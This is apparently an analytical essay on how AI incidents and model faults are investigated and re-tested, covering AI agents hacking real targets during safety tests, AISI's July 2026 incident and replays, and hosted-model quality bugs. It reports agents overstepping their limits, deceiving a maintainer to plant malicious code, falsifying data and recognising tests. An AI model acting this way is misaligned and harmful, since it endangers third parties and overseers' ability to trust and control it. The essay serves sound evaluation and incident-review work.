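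Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the open connection. It could make this substantial revision because it still had the models and could run them again. It also told readers which earlier claim was wrong and said it had made that claim because it wanted to disclose quickly. If it had corrected the claim silently, readers could not have told whether the facts had changed or only the interpretation.

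Anthropic was properly cautious about whether Mythos 5 privately knew that the internet was real. It examined the model's internal activity with two tools. One found signals associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions where the model called its environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text. The other sometimes described the environment as real when the model's text did not. Anthropic calls these results "inconclusive on their own" and only weakly suggestive, explains that the second tool can invent things, and offers an innocent explanation for some of that tool's output. Readers can see that Anthropic examined the question, which way the evidence leans, and why it is inconclusive.

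Anthropic words other negative findings in the same assessment less consistently. In discussing severity, it states without qualification that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, but later it writes that it "found no evidence" of attempts to evade oversight. The second wording is safer, particularly because Anthropic had not investigated the January run as deeply as the others.

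### Comparing three models on three accidents

In July Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison, but then tentatively drew one. The newest of the three models had stopped after identifying its target as real, which Anthropic called consistent with more advanced models responding better. Later in the post, Anthropic gave the same fact as one of its reasons for "cautious optimism".

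The September replays cast doubt on this. Anthropic restarted the research model at the point where it had recognised a real company and let it take up to ten actions. The model backed off in 5.5% of the replays. Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck, though it adds that a model that rarely stops at any one point may still stop eventually. If each set of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions depend heavily on one another, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

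Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that the model could not solve within the stated scope, and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action. The rate was 22% for Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in the July comparison, and 82% for Mythos 5. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, had rates of 31% and 33%. Anthropic emphasises that this is a clear improvement on Mythos 5, but the newer models did no better than Opus 4.7. These rates depend on the automated tester, which tries to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that called the exercise a simulation were correct. Even so, this controlled comparison does not support the steady improvement that Anthropic thought it might have seen in July.

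### Waiting for METR

Nearly everything known about the four incidents still comes from Anthropic. The company announced in September that METR would investigate them under an initial eight-week agreement, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR could presumably establish whether the January run was on the original list. As of early December 2026, METR does not seem to have published its report on the incidents.

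METR has published other work on Anthropic that readers could mistake for that report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a document that Anthropic had written. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that assessment. The incident report may be less heavily redacted, since METR can publish on incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of details such as customer data and model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic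 grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

### Companies that had not looked

Until 23 July Anthropic could have said truthfully that it knew of no such incident, because it had not looked, even though the January break-in was about six months old. Other developers were in the same position until they checked their own tests. The Next Web mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test, and refers to its own summer coverage of breaches at three labs that shared a vendor. Once a contractor's environment has failed for one customer, a lack of reports from its other customers is very little reassurance. The Next Web also points out that legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it, so a company that would rather not report has a reason not to search.

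METR also had to examine its own tests. In August, METR (2026) wrote that after an "initial scan" it "currently" had no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during those tests, and promised a fuller update. This is a good way to report an early result because it makes clear that the search isn't finished.

OpenAI disclosed six incidents in its announcement of 16 September, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). By late September, tens of thousands were under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic and by outside security researchers, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources. Mills's sources said these included incidents in internal testing and in the real world, successful and failed attempts, and deliberate efforts to make a model misbehave. The report gives no count for any of these groups.

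It also doesn't give a firm total of runs; the sources say only that companies conduct hundreds of thousands or more. Thirty thousand incidents would be 10% of 300,000 runs, but only 0.006% of an archive as large as the one Anthropic searched.

Mills writes that most of the incidents "are not known to have caused real-world harm". That could describe a case that investigators have studied and cleared, or one that they have not yet opened. The company can close the first, but it still has to investigate the second and may need to warn someone in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* changed the phrase to "most yet to cause real-world harm", which means that the harm has not happened.

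## The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident and later simulated tests

The incident that Anthropic left out of its September assessment took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026 AISI was comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent has to break into. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some against real people, in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

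Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent deceived people to win approval for the code, but a human maintainer refused it.

AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so none of them had to escape to get online. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual traffic, and AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. It then reviewed the full set of runs with automated scans and expert readers. The findings therefore come from AISI's review of its own test, although AISI wrote in August that it intended METR to carry out an independent review.

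### How AISI and the press described the harm

AISI limits its claims about real-world harm to what it knows. In its technical report, it writes that the attempts were unsuccessful and that, "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted" (quoted in Willison's 2026 blog post, *Incident Report*). In its public summary, it writes that its investigation "has not identified" any such harm.

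Several journalists reported that there was no harm, when AISI had said only that it had found no evidence of any. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reported that AISI had "stressed that none of the attempts caused real-world harm". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) put the words "No damage done" above a paragraph that correctly said AISI had not found any. By October, The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) had dropped the qualification altogether, mentioning in passing that no real-world harm was caused. Accurate wording is hardly longer. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* says AISI found "no evidence that anyone was harmed", and *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, a news item from the law firm Pinsent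 Masons, says AISI was "not aware" of any harm.

AISI's search was probably good at finding harm that occurred while the agents were running, because a transcript records whatever came back to the agent. It was worse at finding later harm, such as a stranger opening a malicious file the next day and telling nobody. AISI contacted the affected parties and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there. Those steps make undetected harm less likely, but AISI does not estimate how much it could have missed, so the right entry is "no harm found" with a description of the search.

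Saying only that no harm occurred also leaves out AISI's finding that some actions had "a limited real-world effect". One such effect probably occurred when a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment to see what it did. According to a diagram from the technical report that Willison describes, the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI evidently doesn't count this as harm, which is defensible.

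The record on Sol is stronger. One of its two actions was to expose a server holding attack code to the public internet. OpenAI (2026) writes that the setup did not work and that there is "no evidence" that any real system of the relevant kind contacted the server. iTnews adds that none would have, because of the way Sol had configured it. If that is right, it comes close to a clearance, because it explains why the harm could not have happened rather than relying on an absence of records.

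AISI also writes that there is "no clear indication" of similar activity outside testing, but it describes no search of ordinary use, so that question is best treated as unexamined. It did begin checking its own past evaluations, and had scanned around 40,000 transcripts when iTnews reported the case.

### What a re-test can prove

How much AISI can prove by running the same models again depends on the claim.

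| Claim | Evidence it needs | Suitable standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do this | One valid run | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Rate: the model does this in some share of runs | Many runs under the same conditions | A stated confidence level, commonly 95% |
| Cause: a given condition led to the original event | Runs with that condition and runs without it | Balance of probabilities |

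In August, AISI wrote that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", but that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was in other contexts. It described the evidence on what the agent had believed as mixed.

The strict standard suits capability because a single well-documented run can meet it. Any remaining doubts are about whether the run was valid, and more runs of the same kind do not remove them. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports a later AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of the runs that it could complete. A setup error had placed both models further inside the network than AISI intended. The 23 successes prove beyond reasonable doubt that the models can take over the network from the inside. Neither these runs nor more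 like them can show whether the models could get in from outside, but one run from the correct starting point could.

The original transcripts of the July incident show that Mythos 5 can attempt such an attack, so no re-test is needed to establish that. Whether it can succeed against an alert human is a separate question, and in July it did not. A failure to reproduce a behaviour puts an upper limit on its rate but never refutes a claim that the model is capable of it.

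### Ten runs in 122

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. The usual way to express the uncertainty in such a figure is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. Wilson's version works well for small counts. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

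For ten in 122, this gives a range of 4.5% to 14.4%. But the formula assumes that every run had the same chance of going wrong, and the runs came from seven models with different chances. AISI gives the number of runs for the two models that misbehaved and says that both of Sol's actions came from one run. The other counts follow by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
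|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The pooled 8.2% largely reflects how AISI divided its runs among the models, and no single model had that rate. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, it could have expected an unsanctioned action in about 25 of them.

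The error matters to anyone trying to reproduce the behaviour. At the pooled rate of 8.2%, a reviewer who runs the test 20 times has an 18% chance of never seeing the behaviour, and needs 36 runs to bring that chance below 5%. At Mythos 5's rate, 13 runs are enough, or 25 if the true rate is at the bottom of its interval. At Sol's rate, the reviewer needs 104 runs. A reviewer who relied on the pooled rate and ran Sol 36 times would have a 35% chance of missing the behaviour, even if Sol's rate had not changed since July.

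The intervals in the table are also too narrow, because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for other agents, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that Sol, in one of its two actions, used a credential that another developer's agent had left in the open. One early decision may therefore account for several of the ten runs. The prompts also varied, because in "a number of runs" a mistake by AISI led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. A re-test to measure Mythos 5's rate should use one prompt and remove anything agents left behind in earlier runs.

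A rate also depends on what the tester counts. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes an AISI study, published a week before the incident came to light, in which Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. AISI counted any out-of-scope or prohibited action as cheating, while the July figure of 2.9% covers only unsanctioned action on the live internet.

Detecting rare behaviours takes far more test runs than detecting common ones. Apollo Research, one of the outside groups that tested GPT-6 Astra before release, gave the model a research task and checked whether it falsified data. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that it did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. If Apollo had given Astra only 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. It would have needed about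 1,760 runs to bring that chance below 5%. In a further 20,000 runs, Apollo explained what harm inaccurate data could do, and Astra falsified nothing. This puts the upper limit on the rate at 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate without the explanation. Apollo was only slightly reassured by these results because Astra often recognised that it was in a test.

Testers can avoid some of these runs by deciding during the evaluation when they have enough. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which continues an evaluation where the uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise or stable enough. Estimating an 8.2% rate to within two percentage points either way takes about 720 runs. Stopping as soon as the behaviour appears and reporting one case in that number of runs would be a mistake, because with a true rate of 8.2%, the reported rate would average 22%.

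### The simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September AISI published results from a new set of simulated tests, run before Astra's release with the filters against hacking switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The targets were simulated and outside the assigned task.

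Help Net Security does not give the number of runs, which readers need to judge these figures. If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, the smallest number of runs per model that yields both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. The intervals would then be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. With ten times as many runs, they would shrink to 25–33% and 4–9%. Astra is clearly worse than Sol on this test in both cases. Even with no attacks in 48 runs, GPT-5.5 could still have a true attack rate of about 6%, so AISI could not claim on that basis that it behaves better than Sol.

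AISI's simulations resemble the situation an agent could face in July, but they do not recreate it. Gooding describes an earlier round, reported in OpenAI's documentation for Astra, in which AISI set difficult hacking challenges after earlier attempts had failed and made internet access seem accidentally available. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that in the September tests AISI also gave the model a summary of failed attempts.

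The simulation differed greatly from the July incident, however. In July the internet was real, and the maintainer was a person who refused the code. In the simulation, according to Punto Informatico, the reviewer was deceived and approved it. The September tests measured how often an attack was completed, and by that measure the July rate was zero in 122. The reported results also don't include Mythos 5, which was responsible for nearly everything that went wrong in July. AISI can conclude from these tests that Astra behaves this way in this kind of situation, and roughly how often, but not why Mythos 5 did so.

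AISI acknowledges another limit: the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Repeating the test with a reply that refused permission would show how much of the 29.2% depends on that detail.

Astra's rates on other tests show how little one of them says about the next.

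| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| Apollo Research: falsified data | 36% | 0.17% |
| AISI: completed a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks far better than Sol on OpenAI's and Apollo's tests, but far worse on AISI's. All three results may be right. A review that reports a rate should name both the model and the test, because it would be false to say in general that Astra respects its limits or that it ignores them.

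### Changing one condition

Outside experts disagreed about what caused the July incident. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the agents had done what people built them and set them up to do: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought that similar behaviour at several developers suggested a persistent problem in the models themselves. These explanations could be tested by changing the setup and the model separately to see which change affects the behaviour.

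AISI had not told the July agents what they could and could not do on the internet. It lists this among the possible causes and has tested it. In the earlier round of simulations with Astra, it left the question open in one set of runs and expressly prohibited internet use in another. Gooding reports that Astra pursued attacks on outside projects in 60 of 499 runs without the prohibition (12.0%) and in 2 of 500 with it (0.4%). The intervals, 9.5–15.2% and 0.1–1.4%, are far apart. This is strong evidence that a clear instruction affects Astra's behaviour, at least in simulation, and it supports Mitchell.

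On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published replays of the July incident from points partway through the task. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's replays from one such point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. Three other models began it between 0% and 13% of the time under similar conditions. The choice of model made a very large difference in roughly the same situation, as Hobbhahn's explanation predicts. The comparison is slightly unfair because the other models had to continue work they might never have begun, but that seems unlikely to account for a gap of 70 points.

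The 83% rate is consistent with the nine runs in 43 because it applies to a model already on the verge of an attack, and most of the July runs never got that far. Starting late also reduces the number of runs needed. From the beginning of the task, where the rate is 20.9%, a tester needs about 190 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a change that halves the rate, at the usual 95% confidence level. From a point where the rate is 83%, the tester needs about 20. However, a replay can only test what mattered after its starting point. If a prompt misled the agent ten hours earlier, the effects of that prompt are already in the material that the replayed model receives.

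AISI used its own replays to test the most charitable explanation, that Mythos 5 honestly mistook its target for part of the exercise. According to the Indian Express, AISI gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. In some versions, AISI edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If the attack had been an honest mistake, this edit should have lowered the attack rate, but it did not.

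Mythos 5 may not have believed the edit. It kept arguing that its targets were simulated, and in a replay they were. Two other results make this explanation less persuasive. When AISI asked, the model agreed that the attack would be harmful, then attacked anyway. It also erred in only one direction, never wrongly arguing that a target was real. A confused but honest reasoner would presumably make both kinds of mistake. AISI probably has good reason to reject an honest mistake as the full explanation, although it accepts that written reasoning alone cannot establish why the model acted as it did.

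The method can also identify a condition that affects a model's behaviour. When Anthropic replayed its own Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, apparently because the clues cast doubt on its authority.

### Whether a re-test can explain the original event

A sceptic can object that a re-test shows only what a model tends to do, and that none of these runs is the July incident itself. AISI's summary also left out part of the record that the original agent had built up. On this view, AISI may learn a great deal about Mythos 5 without ever learning why one agent acted as it did that week.

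The objection is correct about particular facts, such as whether somebody opened one of the agent's files. Only records from July can establish those facts, so no number of replays can turn "no harm found" into a clearance.

An explanation is different, because it implies something about other runs. Anyone who claims that the missing instruction led to the attack is also claiming that, with the instruction, such attacks would be rarer. Let *r*₁ be the rate with the suspected condition present and *r*₀ the rate with it removed, and assume that removing it never provokes an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Then the share of attacks that would not have happened without the condition is

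(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁.

This share exceeds one half whenever the condition more than doubles the rate. A reviewer can then say, on the balance of probabilities, that a given attack would not have occurred without the condition. For Astra and the missing prohibition, the share is 97%, or about 85% using the least favourable end of each interval. A stricter standard would leave nearly every cause inconclusive, since nobody can rerun the original event with one thing changed.

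The 97% figure applies to the July incident only if Mythos 5 responds to a prohibition as Astra does. That is doubtful, because Mythos 5 carried on after learning that its target was a real person. AISI could test this by rerunning the July task from the beginning and telling Mythos 5 to use the internet only to download tools. Until someone reports such a test, the missing instruction is only a plausible cause of the July attack.

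Several conditions are also likely to pass this test. Without internet access no agent could have reached a real person, so by this formula open access accounts for 100% of the July actions. The missing instruction might account for most of them too. The shares can add up to more than 100% because an attack may need several conditions at once, so removing any one of them would prevent it. Pinsent Masons notes that the technical report names five possible contributing factors. A reviewer can record a separate finding on each without choosing one as the cause.

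The data on one of those factors, the faulty prompt, may already exist. AISI writes that the faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed. The fault was therefore not necessary for the behaviour, but it may have made it more common. Counting runs and unsanctioned actions under each version of the prompt would give a first answer, though a rough one for Mythos 5, which had only nine such runs. For a better answer, AISI would have to run the model again, which it can do only while the developer gives it access, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* shows that this access is not guaranteed.

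## Complaints about hosted models that could not be reproduced

When AISI re-ran Mythos 5, it could choose the prompt, the tools and the starting point. Customers of a hosted model, which runs on its provider's machines, see only their request and the answer. Their complaints that the model has got worse can be correct even when the provider can't reproduce the fault. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each investigated a wave of such complaints. Neither saw a clear problem in its own data at first, but both later found real faults.

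### Three bugs at Anthropic

Some users began to complain about Claude's answers in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company had trouble telling these complaints from normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent, and found three bugs, all in the systems that serve the models rather than in the models themselves.

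| Bug | Start | Known effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Began 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
| Misconfigured servers produced stray output, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September; no share given | 2 September |
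| A compiler fault sometimes dropped the most probable next token | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5; no share given | 4 September for Haiku 3.5 |

How common the first bug appears depends heavily on what one counts. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it. A tester who sent 100 messages in one conversation would have learned little more about the routing than from sending one.

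Standard evaluations had little chance of showing a fault this rare. Suppose a model normally scores 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers and the model fails all of those, its score falls by 0.64 percentage points, well within the 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. Anthropic says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which would make the drop smaller. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had encountered the fault.

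The third bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 "after extensive investigation", but withdrew the change there anyway. This is a good example of keeping the finding, that the evidence on Sonnet 4 was insufficient, separate from the decision to withdraw a change that was easy to undo.

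Anthropic was less careful in its interim updates. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, stated on 9 September that a bug had affected some Sonnet 4 requests. Eight days later, in the postmortem, Anthropic wrote only that what appears to be the same bug could have done so, and did not mention the correction. The status entry also called the routing bug resolved, although the fix may not have reached all of Anthropic's own platform until a week later. In the same entry, Anthropic promised to keep monitoring complaints about Opus 4.1. The postmortem confirms four days of corrupted output from that model, but Anthropic does not say whether those four days explain all the complaints.

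Anthropic also states that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load, but nothing in the postmortem would let an outsider check this.

### A week's search at OpenAI

Complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. Writing for the Codex team, Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had seen no immediate problem in its own use of the product or in its main metrics. The team still investigated. It moved all OpenAI staff onto the set-up that customers used, and one group spent a week solely on proposing possible causes and rejecting or fixing each one.

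| Outcome | Matter examined |
|---|---|
| Fault found | Slightly worse results on some older hardware; repeated summarising of long conversations; a sampling bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, in under 0.25% of sessions; deleting and re-creating files after a failed edit; retrying slow tasks with ever longer time limits |
| Cause excluded | Versions of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards; web search; two months of prompt changes; two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model |
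| Not explained | A consistent decline over time |

The team based its hardware finding on evaluations of each type of machine and, separately, on statistical models of how many users stayed from hour to hour, with inputs that included hardware, time of day and software version. Both pointed to the older machines. For the software that passes requests to the model, the team reviewed over 100 code changes and compared the raw tokens that different versions had sent over several months. Comparing tokens is a strong way to exclude a cause because it shows exactly what changed. The comparison revealed the two line breaks, which the team judged harmless after an analysis that Tibo does not describe.

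Tibo says in the first sentence that the team has "not found a conclusive large issue" that would explain a consistent decline. This wording rightly allows for either a large fault that the team missed or several small ones. He then says the team believes the cause is a mixture of changing behaviour and minor faults. He may be right, but he does not estimate how many complaints the known faults account for. He also doesn't say how many runs the evaluations included or how small a decline they could have detected. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the team ruled out harm from web search and the prompt changes or merely failed to detect it.

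In late October, OpenAI released a feedback command that let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had handled it, and the team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. The team could not have collected the same details when users complained in September. During the investigation, it retired the older hardware and removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn pieces of software on or off. Both changes probably helped customers, but anyone who wants to re-test a complaint from September would now have to rebuild the old set-up.

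### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic received a second wave of complaints in March 2026, this time mainly about Claude Code, and again neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problem at first. By late April it had found three causes, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March (reversed on 7 April), introduced a bug on 26 March that erased the model's earlier reasoning (fixed on 10 April), and added an instruction on 16 April to keep answers short (reversed on 20 April).

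The bug of 26 March shows how easily a competent tester can miss a fault. It began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so anyone who opened a fresh session to check a complaint would not have seen it. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the version that customers had, and took more than a week to confirm the cause.

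The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the system prompt to measure their effects and used a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop. Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran, and one bad result among many could be chance, but the drop appeared in two models, which makes chance less likely.

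Fortune (2026) reports that several users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, and quotes one who doubted that all the issues were resolved. That doubt was reasonable, because Anthropic had said that it had resolved the three issues it found, which is a narrower claim than having explained every complaint.

### Why a fault can vanish in a re-test

A re-test is a search, and its detection probability is close to zero if it leaves out the condition that triggers the fault.

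| Fault | What the re-test has to share |
|---|---|
| Claude requests on the wrong servers, 2025 | The faulty route |
| Claude's dropped tokens, 2025 | The number of requests processed together, and the surrounding software |
| Weaker Codex results, 2025 | The older hardware |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, 2026 | A session left idle for over an hour |
| Files deleted by GPT-5.6, 2026 | Full access to the computer, usually with no sandbox |

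The last row comes from Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026). OpenAI investigated a handful of reports and found that the deletions happened mostly when users had given Codex full access and turned off its protections. A tester who left the protections on might well have dismissed the reports.

Server load can also change a model's answers, and it is harder to see than any of these settings. Testers often set a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable next token and ought to give the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why it usually doesn't. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions.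 If two candidate tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

The lab sent one open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". If an agent's harmful action had depended on the rarer wording, a single re-test would have missed it 99.2% of the time.

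Engineers can remove this variation when they control the servers. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test the best version took 42 seconds instead of 26. Differences in hardware also cause variation. Yuan and colleagues compared 12 combinations of hardware and batch size in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Cooper, Jeong and colleagues report in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) that accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9%. Cooper's team has since made the main calculations give identical results, down to the last bit, across three generations of Nvidia chips.

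But making a test exactly repeatable can hide a fault. Anthropic's compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, so a laboratory that fixed the batch size for repeatability could have run its test many times without seeing the fault.

### What to preserve for a comparable re-test

An investigator comparing a later run with the original has to match six things, or record which ones they could not match.

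1. **The exact model version.** A product name is not enough, because a provider can point the same name at a different model.
2. **The system instructions**, including anything the software inserts by itself. One model that Cooper and colleagues tested receives the current date in its instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, answers to as many as 37.6% of the prompts differed between chips, although none would have differed otherwise.
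3. **The sampling settings**, such as temperature and reasoning effort. A fixed random seed repeats the random choices but, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, not the rounding or the batch. Some settings are unavailable. A paper on removing patient details from medical notes, *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), notes that Amazon Bedrock rejects any temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.8.
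4. **The state of the tools**: files, permissions, earlier turns of the conversation and, as the Claude Code bug showed, the time between them.
5. **The retrieved documents.** If the model looks things up in a collection that people keep editing, the investigator needs the text the model received that day.
6. **The serving set-up**: hardware, software version, route and batch size. Customers almost never know these, so the provider has to log them.

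If all six match and the fault does not appear in enough runs to catch it at the suspected rate, the reviewer is close to being able to clear the model. If any are unknown, the reviewer should list them alongside the finding "not reproduced".

The order of collection matters because some of this evidence disappears within seconds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank it by how fast it decays. The contents of the chip's memory disappear first, followed by the full text that the model received, which is usually lost with the request unless someone logged it. Logs, document collections and records of tool use last longer, and model weights and training data last longest. The durable evidence is often the best for explaining a cause, but the party that first suffers the harm is usually the least able to access it.

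### Full, partial and outside-only access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise their process model for AI investigations around what the investigator can reach.

| Access | Typical investigator | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| Full ("white-box") | The provider | A causal account. The investigator can compare the weights with a known good copy and trace behaviour to training data, though these methods are often approximate. |
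| Partial ("grey-box") | A company that uses another firm's model | A partial reconstruction from logs, prompts, documents and tool records, with re-tests of the parts the company controls |
| Outside only ("black-box") | A regulator or an ordinary customer | A pattern of behaviour, with low confidence about its cause |

The paper's running example is a financial assistant that starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider concludes with high confidence that poisoned training examples caused the behaviour. The firm that deployed the assistant shows that a suspicious document alone does not reproduce it, and reaches medium confidence. The regulator can demonstrate the harmful pattern but can't tell whether the fault is in the model or its inputs, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The deploying firm's report to the authorities grades each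 claim separately, which is much more useful than one grade for the whole investigation.

In practice, access does not fit neatly into three columns. In 2025 Anthropic had the weights, the servers and the code, but its engineers could not freely read the conversations that users were complaining about. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts but could not run the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that investigators often have only partial access of this kind, and they call their workflow a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real cases.

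They expect the EU's AI Act to help, because it requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and providers to keep the logs. That would raise the minimum an investigator with partial access can expect to find. The Act does not define a way to prove which model version produced a given answer.

### Detecting a silent change from outside

Customers can at least test whether a hosted model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send it the single letter "x" again and again and ask for one token in reply. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the leading candidates for that token. These fluctuate between identical requests, so the test compares averages from two periods. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the average log probabilities of token *i* in each period, and *m* is the number of tokens seen, the test statistic is

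*S* = (1/*m*) Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|.

The tester then pools the two sets of answers, splits them at random many times, and counts how often *S* is at least as large as it was for the original sets. If this happens rarely, the model or the system that serves it has probably changed. In trials on open models, the method could detect a single step of further training.

The team checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months, using a stricter rule that flagged a change only when *S* was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It found 37 suspected changes in 29 models. No provider has confirmed any of them. When the team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so the cause of these 37 suspected changes remains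 unknown.

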